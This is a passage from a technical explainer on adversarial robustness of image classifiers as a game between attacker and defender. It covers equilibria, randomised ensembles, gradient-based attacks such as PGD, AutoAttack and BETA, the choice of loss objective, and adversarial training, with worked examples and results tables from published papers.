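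An attacker who moves first must fix an altered version of every input before he knows which network will classify it. Gao and colleagues prove that a best attack of this kind exists for networks of a fixed architecture. They connect it to *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), in which Bose and colleagues study an attacker with no access to the model he wants to fool. According to Gao and colleagues, Bose and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium exists if the attacker chooses from certain probability distributions and the defender's strategy set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex set, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no network of the same size can compute.

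The order of play can also make no difference. If the classes lie far enough apart and one of the available networks classifies inputs correctly under every permitted perturbation, the defender can reveal that network and lose nothing. Moving first hurts her only when every available network has a weakness that the attacker can exploit once he sees the network.

### Pure equilibria and the cost of attacking

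Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, asked when a single classifier and a single attack can form a Nash equilibrium. They sometimes can if the attacker incurs no penalty for perturbing inputs. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves with the same spread, centred at −2 and 2, and the attacker can move each input by up to 0.5. The best boundary is 0. The attacker shifts each class 0.5 towards the other, which moves the centres to −1.5 and 1.5. The best boundary is still 0 and the attacker can't cause any more errors, so neither side gains by changing.

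Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as pathological because the attacker alters even inputs that he cannot push over the decision boundary. They therefore subtract a penalty from his payoff, either a fixed amount λ for each input he moves or an amount proportional to the distance he moves it. He gains 1 for each error, and λ lies between 0 and 1. His perturbations must still stay within a norm bound.

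With a penalty per input, the attacker moves only inputs that he can push over the boundary. In the example, he moves the positive inputs between 0 and 0.5 to the negative side and the negative inputs between −0.5 and 0 to the positive side. The strip between 0 and 0.5 now contains only negative inputs. The defender's best response is to label that strip negative, and the attacker then has to change his attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that, whichever penalty applies, no pair of a single classifier and a single attack is stable. An attack designed to work on every classifier therefore does strictly less harm than one tailored to the classifier in use.

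Pinot and colleagues also conclude that no deterministic classifier ensures optimal robustness against all attacks, while Gao and colleagues say that an optimally robust network exists. The two results concern different games, but they would be compatible even in the same game. Pinot and colleagues look for a classifier that is the best reply to the attack it provokes, while Gao and colleagues look for the best commitment, which is the network with the lowest loss once the attacker has replied. A defender who has to release one network needs only the best commitment, and one can exist without a pure equilibrium, as row 1 of the matrix above shows.

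### Choosing a classifier at random

A defender who picks one of several classifiers at random for each input can make the attacker guess. For example, suppose the attacker can fool either of two classifiers on a given input, but not both with the same perturbation. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker always succeeds. If the defender chooses by tossing a fair coin, the attacker has to target one classifier without knowing which will be used, and the expected error falls from 1 to ½.

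That figure is for a single attempt. If the attacker can try again and the defender draws again each time, the attacker has a 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%, chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A coin toss therefore helps much less against someone who can keep sending a malicious file until it gets through than it does when each input comes only once.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) built a complete game around such a case in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Half the inputs are negative, all at 0. The other half are positive, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels only inputs below −½ positive, and the other labels only inputs above ½ positive. Each misclassifies a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack.

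If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers, the attacker can still move every positive input to 0, where both answer "negative". He can also move the negative input to −1 or 1, but either move fools only one classifier. The total error is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If he always moved the negative input to 1, she could use only the classifier that answers "positive" below −½, and the error would fall to ½. He prevents this by tossing a coin to choose between −1 and 1. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy, so the value of the game is ¾.

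Randomising cuts the defender's error rate from 1 to ¾ only because the example from Meunier and colleagues limits her to poor classifiers. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything would be wrong on half of the inputs, attacked or not, which is better than the coin toss.

Their main theorem covers the general game, in which the defender chooses a probability distribution over classifiers and the attacker can move each input at random within its norm ball. The loss must be bounded and satisfy a mild continuity condition, which the plain error count meets for ordinary networks. Under these conditions, the lowest loss the defender can guarantee when she reveals her distribution equals the highest loss the attacker can force when he reveals his. Neither player is therefore worse off for moving first, provided the random draws stay secret.

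An exact Nash equilibrium exists if some distribution over classifiers achieves the defender's lowest loss, which is always the case when the set of classifiers is finite. Otherwise, she can get as close to that loss as she likes. Without an attacker, she would gain nothing by randomising, because the average error of several classifiers is never lower than the error of the best one. Once the attacker knows her distribution, he gains nothing by randomising either, because his expected payoff would be an average over single perturbations, and the best of them does at least as well.

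Pal and Vidal, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), describe a game in which neither player needs to randomise. The classifier is fixed, and both players add a vector to its input at the same time, each with an ℓ2 budget of ε. The attacker can choose a different vector for each input, but the defender must add the same one to every input. Pal and Vidal assume that the decision boundary is flat within a distance of 2ε around each input. The attacker's best move is then to move the input the full ε straight towards the boundary, whatever the defender does, so the order of play does not matter.

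The defender's best response is to shift the inputs by a vector that puts as many of them as possible out of the attacker's reach. Suppose one input lies 0.5 from a straight boundary, another lies 1.5 from it on the other side, and ε = 0.9. The attacker can push only the nearer input across. If the defender shifts both inputs by 0.5 in the direction that moves the nearer one away from the boundary, both end up 1.0 from it and the attacker can push neither across. Pal and Vidal first let the defender draw at random from all the equally good vectors, and call this a form of randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input. They then point out that using any one of those vectors works just as well.

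They tested an approximation of this defence on pairs of classes from MNIST, measuring accuracy with the boundary replaced by a flat one around each input. Average accuracy rose from 53.3% to 71.2% under the equilibrium attack and from 71.9% to 94.0% under a weaker one. These results support the theory in a setting built to satisfy its assumption, but they do not measure how well the defence would work against an attacker who exploits the curves in a real network's boundary.

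### Do random mixtures work for deep networks?

Pinot and colleagues proved that a random mixture can beat any single classifier in their game, which penalizes attacking. The defender adds a second classifier to the original, chosen as the best response to the attack on the original. In a small example, the attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Retraining it protects five of them but exposes four others, which leaves seven vulnerable. If the defender instead chooses with equal probability between the original and the second classifier, two of the old attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones each work half the time, for an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successful attacks.

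The theorem for a penalty of λ per moved input requires the defender to use the original classifier with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ. This condition explains much of the gain because it keeps the second classifier's probability below λ. An attack that fools only the second classifier then gains the attacker less than the penalty, so the attacker has no reason to make it. As λ approaches zero, the original classifier's probability must approach 1, and the mixture becomes a single classifier. The theorem therefore does not cover the usual norm-bounded game, in which attacks within the budget carry no penalty.

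Their experiments did use unpenalized attacks. They trained one network adversarially and a second on the perturbed images that fooled the first, then combined them in a mixture that picked the second network at random 20% of the time. They attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and projects the result back into the norm ball. Against the mixture, PGD raised the average loss of the two networks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy under attack was 55% for the mixture and 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy was 80% for the mixture and 83% for the single network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 40% for the mixture and 26% for the single network.

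Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that PGD on the average loss can miss perturbations that cause errors. Suppose an input lies at the origin of a plane, and one classifier fails once the first coordinate exceeds 0.9 while the other fails once the second exceeds 0.9. The ℓ2 budget is 1. Moving to (1, 0) fools the first classifier and moving to (0, 1) fools the second, so either move causes an error half the time. The gradient of the average loss points between these two moves, and PGD goes to about (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither classifier. If each classifier's margin is 0.9 minus its coordinate, the average cross-entropy is about 0.60 at that point, higher than the 0.54 at (1, 0). More steps or restarts would not help, because the attack maximises the average loss rather than the error rate.

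Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each classifier, it estimates the direction of the nearest decision boundary and adds a step in that direction to the perturbation found so far. It keeps the step if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that if all the classifiers are linear and classify an input correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that lowers the mixture's accuracy whenever one exists.

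They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' mixtures with five kinds of network. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, adapted PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |

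Every mixture was more accurate than the single network under PGD and less accurate under ARC. The same happened on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 4/255. The single network's accuracy was 24.33%, while the mixture's fell from 35.92% under PGD to 19.54% under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag had chosen the probabilities that gave the best results under PGD, which meant using the first network about 90% of the time. When they varied the probabilities and measured with ARC, using the first network every time worked best.

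The ResNet-20 mixture kept 40.71% accuracy, about what one would expect if the second network contributed almost nothing. The first network keeps 45.66% accuracy and is used 90% of the time, so it contributes about 41 points by itself. The second network had trained only on attacks aimed at the first, so it had little preparation for an attack aimed at itself.

A mixture can fail in the same way even when each network resists attacks designed for the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks from a method called DVERGE, each of which kept about 87% accuracy on perturbations designed for the others. A mixture that chose among the three with equal probability kept 43.36% accuracy under PGD but only 14.88% under ARC.

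None of this contradicts the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, which concerns the best possible mixture. They trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, updating each network against attacks on the whole mixture, and robust accuracy rose by just over one percentage point. They kept the better of two runs for each setting and measured the gain with an adapted form of PGD. The gain is small enough that a better attack could erase it. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

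### When mixing helps

With two classifiers and no penalty on attacks, one can work out exactly when a mixture is worthwhile. The probabilities make no difference on inputs that are safe with both classifiers, or on inputs where a single perturbation fools both. On others, the attacker can fool only one classifier, and he succeeds whenever the defender draws it. On the remaining inputs, as in the coin-toss example, he can fool either classifier but needs a different perturbation for each, so he targets the one the defender uses more often.

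The defender's total error, as a function of the probability that she uses the first classifier, consists of two straight lines that meet at ½. No uneven mixture can therefore beat the best of the probabilities 0, ½ and 1. An even mixture beats both classifiers exactly when the share of inputs that need different perturbations to fool the two classifiers is larger than the gap between their robust accuracies.

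For example, suppose that 40% of inputs are safe with both classifiers and that one perturbation fools both on 25%. The attacker can fool only the first on 5% and only the second on 10%. On the remaining 20%, he can fool either classifier but needs a different perturbation for each. The first classifier has a robust accuracy of 50% and the second 45%. This 5-point gap is well below the 20% of inputs that need different perturbations, and an even mixture reaches 57.5%. If the second classifier's robust accuracy were close to zero, the gap would be about 50 points, and a mixture would be worth using only if the attacker needed different perturbations on about half of all inputs. Pairing a strong network with a fragile one, as in Pinot and colleagues' experiments, is therefore unpromising.

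*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for randomised ensembles to be useful, along with methods for finding the best probabilities. In experiments, its training algorithm, BARRE, produced mixtures of deep networks that withstood strong ℓ∞ attacks. However, the paper reports that mixtures in practice still fall well short of the theoretical limits.

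A defender who can run several classifiers on every input can take a majority vote instead of drawing one at random. Suppose she has three, and no perturbation fools more than one of them. A random draw then fails ⅓ of the time, while a majority vote never fails, however many times the attacker tries. If he can fool any two at once but not all three, the vote always fails and the random draw fails only ⅔ of the time.

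*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) applies this idea to randomised classifiers in general. The defender randomly draws a fixed set of classifiers in advance and takes their majority vote. With enough draws, the vote is very likely to have an adversarial loss closely related to that of the original random classifier. It also always gives the same answer for the same input, which matters in critical decisions. However, it takes more computation, because a vote runs every network on each input and a random mixture runs only one.

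## How is the attacker's best response computed?

The norm-bounded game assumes that the attacker finds the worst permitted perturbation of every input. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives this perturbation. Exact methods are too slow for large deep networks, so the attacker has to search instead and may miss perturbations that would cause an error.

### Linear classifiers

Suppose a classifier answers +1 when the score w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. For an input with label y, the attacker wants y(w·x) to be as low as possible. A perturbation δ adds y(w·δ), so he needs the δ in the norm ball that makes this term lowest. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value that w·u can take when u has a norm of at most 1. With a budget of ε, he can therefore lower the score by ε‖w‖∗ and no more:

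$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

For w = (2, −1, 0.5), the input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) with label +1 has a score of 0.6. The table shows the worst perturbation for ε = 0.2 under each of the three common norms.

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 3.5 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | −0.10 |
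| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 2.29 | (−0.17, 0.09, −0.04) | 0.14 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 2 | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 0.20 |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget changes every coordinate by the full ε, as in the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues. With an ℓ1 budget, the best attack puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight. Only the ℓ∞ attack causes an error here, and with ε = 0.1 it would leave a score of 0.25. The classifier fails when the budget reaches the original score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is about 0.17 for ℓ∞, 0.26 for ℓ2 and 0.30 for ℓ1.

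Under ℓ∞, the worst perturbation is −yε·sign(w), which does not depend on x, so the attacker shifts every input of a class in the same way. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, point out that the attacker can also have many best responses. They use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), which is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. With the weights above and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, an input with a score of 5 keeps a score of at least 4.3, so its loss stays at zero and every allowed perturbation is a best response. The best response is unique if the attacker can make the loss positive and no weight is zero.

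With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each wrong class j. The correct class leads class j by z_y − z_j. This lead is a linear function of the input with weights w_y − w_j, so the attacker can reduce it by up to ε‖w_y − w_j‖∗. He then targets the class for which the remaining lead is smallest.

### From one step to many

A deep network is not linear, but its loss is nearly linear over short distances. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then L(x + δ) is close to L(x) + g·δ for small δ. An attacker who trusts this approximation across the whole ℓ∞ ball can reuse the linear solution and choose

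$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to alter the panda image. It takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The attack can overshoot because the loss may curve inside the ball. If brightening a pixel first raises the loss and then lowers it, the attack still moves the pixel all the way to the edge, past the peak.

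PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, write the ℓ∞ version as

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i,y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Proj moves a point outside the norm ball to the nearest point inside it. One pixel is enough to follow the procedure. Suppose its brightness is 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2.

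1. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, say 125.
2. If a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attack moves to 127 and then to 129.
3. Since 129 is outside the budget, the projection moves the pixel back to 128.
4. The attack recomputes the gradient. If a darker pixel would now raise the loss, it moves to 126.

All the pixels change at the same time, so the best direction for one can shift as the others change. Brightness must also stay between 0 and 255, so a pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255. For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer. After a set number of steps, the attacker can restart from another random point and keep the best result.

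Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 51.98% under the one-step attack, 46.74% under ten-step PGD and 45.91% under forty-step PGD.

### What a search can miss

PGD moves toward a local maximum of the loss, and its starting point affects which one it reaches. Suppose an attacker can move along a line from −1 to 1, and the loss has a low peak at 0.3 and a high one at −0.6, with a valley between them at −0.1. Only the high peak causes an error. With small steps, PGD started from the unperturbed input at 0 ends at 0.3 and fails. A uniformly random start lands on the high peak's side 45% of the time, so five random starts find the error with a probability of about 95%. In an image with thousands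 of pixels, the region of starting points that lead to the error may be tiny. If one start in a thousand leads to the error, fifty random starts find it only about 5% of the time.

A fixed step size can also make the attack keep jumping back and forth across a peak. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the search. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared PGD and APGD on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 500 steps in total for each. PGD fooled the network on 56.55% of the images and APGD on 57.28%. APGD succeeded on almost every image on which PGD did.

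Rounding errors can also disrupt a search. In the earlier example, the scores were 3 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for horse. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would not change its answer on any input, but it would reduce the cross-entropy on this picture from about 0.14 to about 0.000000002 and make the gradient tiny as well. A sign step ignores the gradient's size, so this would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit numbers keep only about seven significant digits, and rounding can distort such a small gradient or turn it into zero.

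Yu and colleagues tested a network that used a defence called neural level sets and had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.12% when PGD maximised cross-entropy, but only 40.07% when PGD minimised the margin. Anyone who ran only the first attack would have overestimated the network's robustness by about 39 points.

### AutoAttack

In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which has become the usual way to compare defences. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

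- **APGD on cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size.
- **APGD on the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR)** runs the same search on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
- **The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB)** looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes and succeeds if that point is within the budget.
- **Square Attack** changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's outputs but no gradients.

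If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the second attack maximises

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

For the cat picture, this is −2/4 = −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if all the scores are ten times larger. Many evaluations, including those in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024), use versions of the second and third attacks that target particular wrong classes.

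The attacks in such a set should differ, so that some succeed on images where others fail. Liu and colleagues also ran C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that tries to reduce the margin, against the same network. PGD and C&W both succeeded on 54.71% of the images. PGD alone succeeded on another 1.84% and C&W alone on 1.57%, so together they succeeded on 58.12%, more than APGD did.

Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four, but it is a useful check because it still works when a defence makes gradients useless. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) treats it as a warning sign if a black-box attack does better than the white-box ones, or if extra PGD steps don't lower accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was much less effective than the others on the networks tested.

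Yu and colleagues compared AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900 steps, with single attacks of 100 steps each. The table gives accuracy in percent for four CIFAR-10 defences with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.09 | 60.04 |
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
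| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

Before each step, the paper's own rescaled attack divides the scores by the gap between the top two and multiplies them by a factor chosen to keep rounding errors small. On the first three defences, it comes within 0.35 points of AutoAttack with a small fraction of the computation. On MMA training, however, every attack in the table overstates robustness by more than 7 points, and an experimenter can't know in advance which defences will produce such large errors.

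Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to rounding errors, but their remedy, dividing the scores by the gap between the top two, also changes what the attacker maximises. When that gap is small, the division makes all the scores much larger, and cross-entropy then depends almost entirely on the strongest wrong class. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better objective rather than more accurate arithmetic.

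### What should the attacker maximise?

Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy is the wrong objective for an attacker, even if he can maximise it perfectly. A misclassified input always has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the classification error. This bound is useful to the defender, because if she gets the average cross-entropy under the worst attack down to 0.069, at most 10% of inputs can be misclassified. But an attacker who raises the upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the error itself. With ten classes, for example, an input can have a cross-entropy of almost 2.3 and still be classified correctly.

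Their first example puts numbers on the ten-class case described earlier. It compares two lists of class probabilities, where the first class is correct. With a small number set to 0.01, the lists are:

- A = (0.11, 0.09, 0.10, …, 0.10), with a cross-entropy of 2.21
- B = (0.49, 0.51, 0, …, 0), with a cross-entropy of 0.71

The model misclassifies only B, but an attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers A because its loss is higher. As the number of classes grows, A's loss rises without limit, while B's stays near 0.7. This problem doesn't occur with two classes, because cross-entropy then equals ln(1 + e^−margin), so whatever raises it most also lowers the margin most.

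The example does not show whether an attacker would face such a choice with a real classifier, so Robey and colleagues also work out a case with a linear classifier. Inputs have two coordinates, and the scores of the three classes are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), so the scores before the attack are (1, 0, 0). The first class is correct, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.8.

| Attacker's goal | Best perturbation | Resulting scores | Cross-entropy | Error? |
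|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | No |
| Highest score of class 3 relative to class 1 | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Yes |

The first attacker uses his whole budget to lower the correct class's score, which narrows its lead over both wrong classes but doesn't cause an error. The second uses part of his budget to raise one wrong class's score, and this causes an error. The first attacker's perturbation exactly maximizes his objective, so local search is not the reason he fails.

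The same thing happens with real images. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a perturbation with a cross-entropy of 1.196 fails, while another perturbation of the same image succeeds with 1.057. The first leaves the correct class with a probability of 30% and the strongest wrong class with only 20%, while the second gives the correct class 35% and the wrong class 57%. On three CIFAR-10 networks, PGD failed on between 173 and 215 images (about 2% of the test set) on which another attack succeeded. PGD's perturbations of these images had a higher cross-entropy on average than the successful ones, though on some images PGD may simply have stopped at a low local maximum.

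### One search for each wrong class

The attack that Robey and colleagues propose, called BETA for "best targeted attack", treats a network in the way the linear solution treats several classes. For each wrong class j, it searches for the perturbation that raises z_j as far as possible above z_y. It then keeps the most successful one:

$$\max_{j\ne y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

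The sign of the true maximum shows whether the ball contains an error, as with the margin loss that Gao and colleagues use. But BETA searches for that maximum with gradient steps, so, like PGD, it can get stuck and miss an error.

Searching for each wrong class separately can find errors that a search following the strongest wrong class misses. Suppose the attacker starts at 0 and can move along a line from −1 to 1. At position t, the correct class's score exceeds dog's by 1 − 0.8t and horse's by 1.5 + 1.6t. A search that always follows the strongest wrong class starts with dog and stops at t = 1, where the correct class still leads by 0.2. A search for horse moves to t = −1, where the lead is −0.1, and finds the error.

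Robey and colleagues compared BETA, run for 30 steps per wrong class, with AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks available. The networks' accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, so BETA missed only a few errors that AutoAttack found, and it was about five times as fast. However, the targeted version of APGD, run alone for 30 steps, did slightly better than BETA on eight of the nine networks and equally well on the other. BETA's strength therefore seems to come from targeting each wrong class, which AutoAttack already did. BETA also needs more computation as the number of classes grows, from nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 to 999 on the usual thousand-class version of ImageNet.

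Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that the margin is a good objective. For each of three data sets, they ran several attacks on one ResNet-18 network. One of these attacks, the minimum-margin attack, also works on the margin. The table gives accuracy in percent, with running time in minutes in brackets. The budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other two data sets.

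| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 58.39 (5) | 33.55 (5) | 29.36 (7) |
| APGD, DLR | 57.61 (5) | 28.85 (5) | 27.34 (7) |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.01 (2) | 27.90 (2) | 25.66 (5) |
| AutoAttack | 55.54 (104) | 27.68 (45) | 25.26 (50) |

A better objective can still produce a weaker attack, because it may be harder to optimise. In Yu and colleagues' tests, PGD on the margin beat PGD on cross-entropy for twelve of fifteen CIFAR-10 defences under ℓ∞, but lost for the other three and for all five MNIST defences. Liu and colleagues found an even larger difference between norms. On a network trained with MART, C&W succeeded on 53.70% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞, against 48.47% for PGD. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, C&W succeeded on 48.60% and PGD on 60.42%.

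Their own attack, SDM, is designed to combine the two objectives. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages raise the leading wrong class by pushing down lower-ranked ones, and the cycle then repeats. On the MART network, SDM succeeded on 54.43% of images under ℓ∞ and 68.02% under ℓ2, more than any single attack they compared it with. They report that it performs about as well as AutoAttack and that the two together do better than either alone. In their CIFAR-10 results, APGD is slightly ahead of SDM at budgets of 16/255 and above, although they say that SDM beats PGD, C&W and APGD at every budget.

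### A game with two objectives

If the attacker works on the margin while the defender keeps cross-entropy, they no longer play a zero-sum game. The defender solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big],$$

where δ* is the perturbation that solves BETA's problem for the current θ. Like the spam games, this is a bilevel problem. But the spammer of Brückner and Scheffer really wants something other than the filter's errors, whereas here both players still care only about classification errors. Their objectives differ because neither can work directly with an error count that changes in jumps. The defender needs a smooth quantity that stays above the error, and the attacker needs one whose maximum shows whether an error exists.

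In the ordinary game, the defender can treat the worst perturbation as fixed while she updates θ, because it maximises her loss and so a small shift in it has no first-order effect on that loss. BETA's perturbation maximises a different objective, so a small shift can have a first-order effect on her loss, which BETA training leaves out.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks in this way on CIFAR-10 and tested them with five attacks. They report results for the best checkpoint, chosen using held-out images, and for the last one. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across the five attacks. This matters for the last checkpoint of PGD training, which kept 39.45% accuracy under forty-step PGD but 42.62% under APGD, normally the stronger attack.

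| Training method | Clean, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA training loses almost no robustness between the best checkpoint and the last. At the best checkpoint, however, ten-step BETA is only 0.68 points ahead of ten-step PGD in robustness, and twenty-step BETA is only 0.46 points ahead of MART. A defender who stops training at the right time therefore gains little robustness from BETA, and she has to run nine searches per image instead of one. The ten-step version does give her higher clean accuracy.

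### Does the wrong objective cause robust overfitting?

The loss of robustness late in PGD training is an example of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it still rises on training images. Robey and colleagues blame the attacker's objective, because the problem disappeared when they replaced it. But their replacement, BETA, also gives the network a stronger attack to train on, because it runs nine searches on each image. A fairer comparison would have given PGD nine restarts.

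The explanation is also incomplete, because an attacker who maximises the wrong quantity should miss errors on both training and test images. These missed errors could explain why a network is less robust than it seems, but not why its training and test results diverge as training continues.

Other studies point to different causes of robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites work that links it to memorised training examples and to sharp loss landscapes, where small changes in the parameters raise the loss a lot. The paper notes that early stopping and weight averaging reduce the problem, and neither changes what the attacker maximises. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting is milder at a budget of 2/255 than at larger ones. This fits either view, since a small budget also gives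 the attacker less room to raise several wrong scores at once.

Two-class problems would more cleanly test whether the attacker's objective causes robust overfitting. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin give the attacker the same best response, so if robust overfitting still occurred, the objective could not be the cause. Robey and colleagues ran all their experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

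### The defender's loss can mislead too

Robey and colleagues let the defender keep cross-entropy because minimising an upper bound on the error is a well-established approach. Theory supports this in ordinary classification, where cross-entropy is consistent, which means that classifiers whose average loss approaches the lowest possible value also approach the lowest possible error. But according to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), Meunier and others proved in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for every data distribution once an attacker can perturb the inputs.

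A small example shows how consistency fails. Suppose every input is 0 and a fair coin decides whether its label is A or B. A classifier that always predicts A is wrong half the time, and no classifier can do better. Now take a classifier that gives A a lead of 0.01 at exactly 0 and gives B a lead of 0.01 everywhere else. The attacker moves each A input slightly, so that the classifier predicts B, and leaves each B input at 0, where the classifier predicts A. The classifier is then always wrong, but its average cross-entropy is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Making the leads smaller brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

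BETA does not help here, because with two classes its attacker responds the same way as the usual one. The upper bound is still valid, but it only guarantees an error of at most 100%. Labels decided by a coin flip are an extreme case, and the theorem does not show that convex losses fail on realistic data. Le and colleagues cite more recent work by Frank that describes which individual distributions allow a convex loss to be consistent, under certain assumptions.

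A defender may compare two classifiers by their loss under attack. Le and colleagues prove that a lower loss guarantees a lower error only if the loss is the error count multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by an amount that depends only on the label. Cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss do not have this form. With any of them, a classifier that gets almost every input wrong under attack can still have a lower loss than one that gets none wrong.

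Their proof uses classifiers built for the purpose, so it shows what can happen but not how often. But they also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks whose ranking under cross-entropy was reversed under the error count.

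## How does the defender train against a responding attacker?

Ordinary training fits a network to fixed examples, but in the robustness game the examples change with the network because the attacker picks his perturbations after seeing θ. A change to θ that protects an image against his current perturbation may expose it to a different one. The defender needs to know how changing θ affects her loss once the attacker responds, but computing his response to every θ she might consider would take far too long.

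### Attack, then update

Mądry and colleagues alternate between the two players. For each small batch of training images, the defender does the following:

1. She runs PGD against the current network to find a perturbation for each image.
2. She replaces the images with the perturbed versions and keeps the correct labels.
3. She computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ, treats the perturbations as fixed, and takes a step downhill.
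4. She discards the perturbations and moves on to the next batch.

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training with a ten-step attack uses about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

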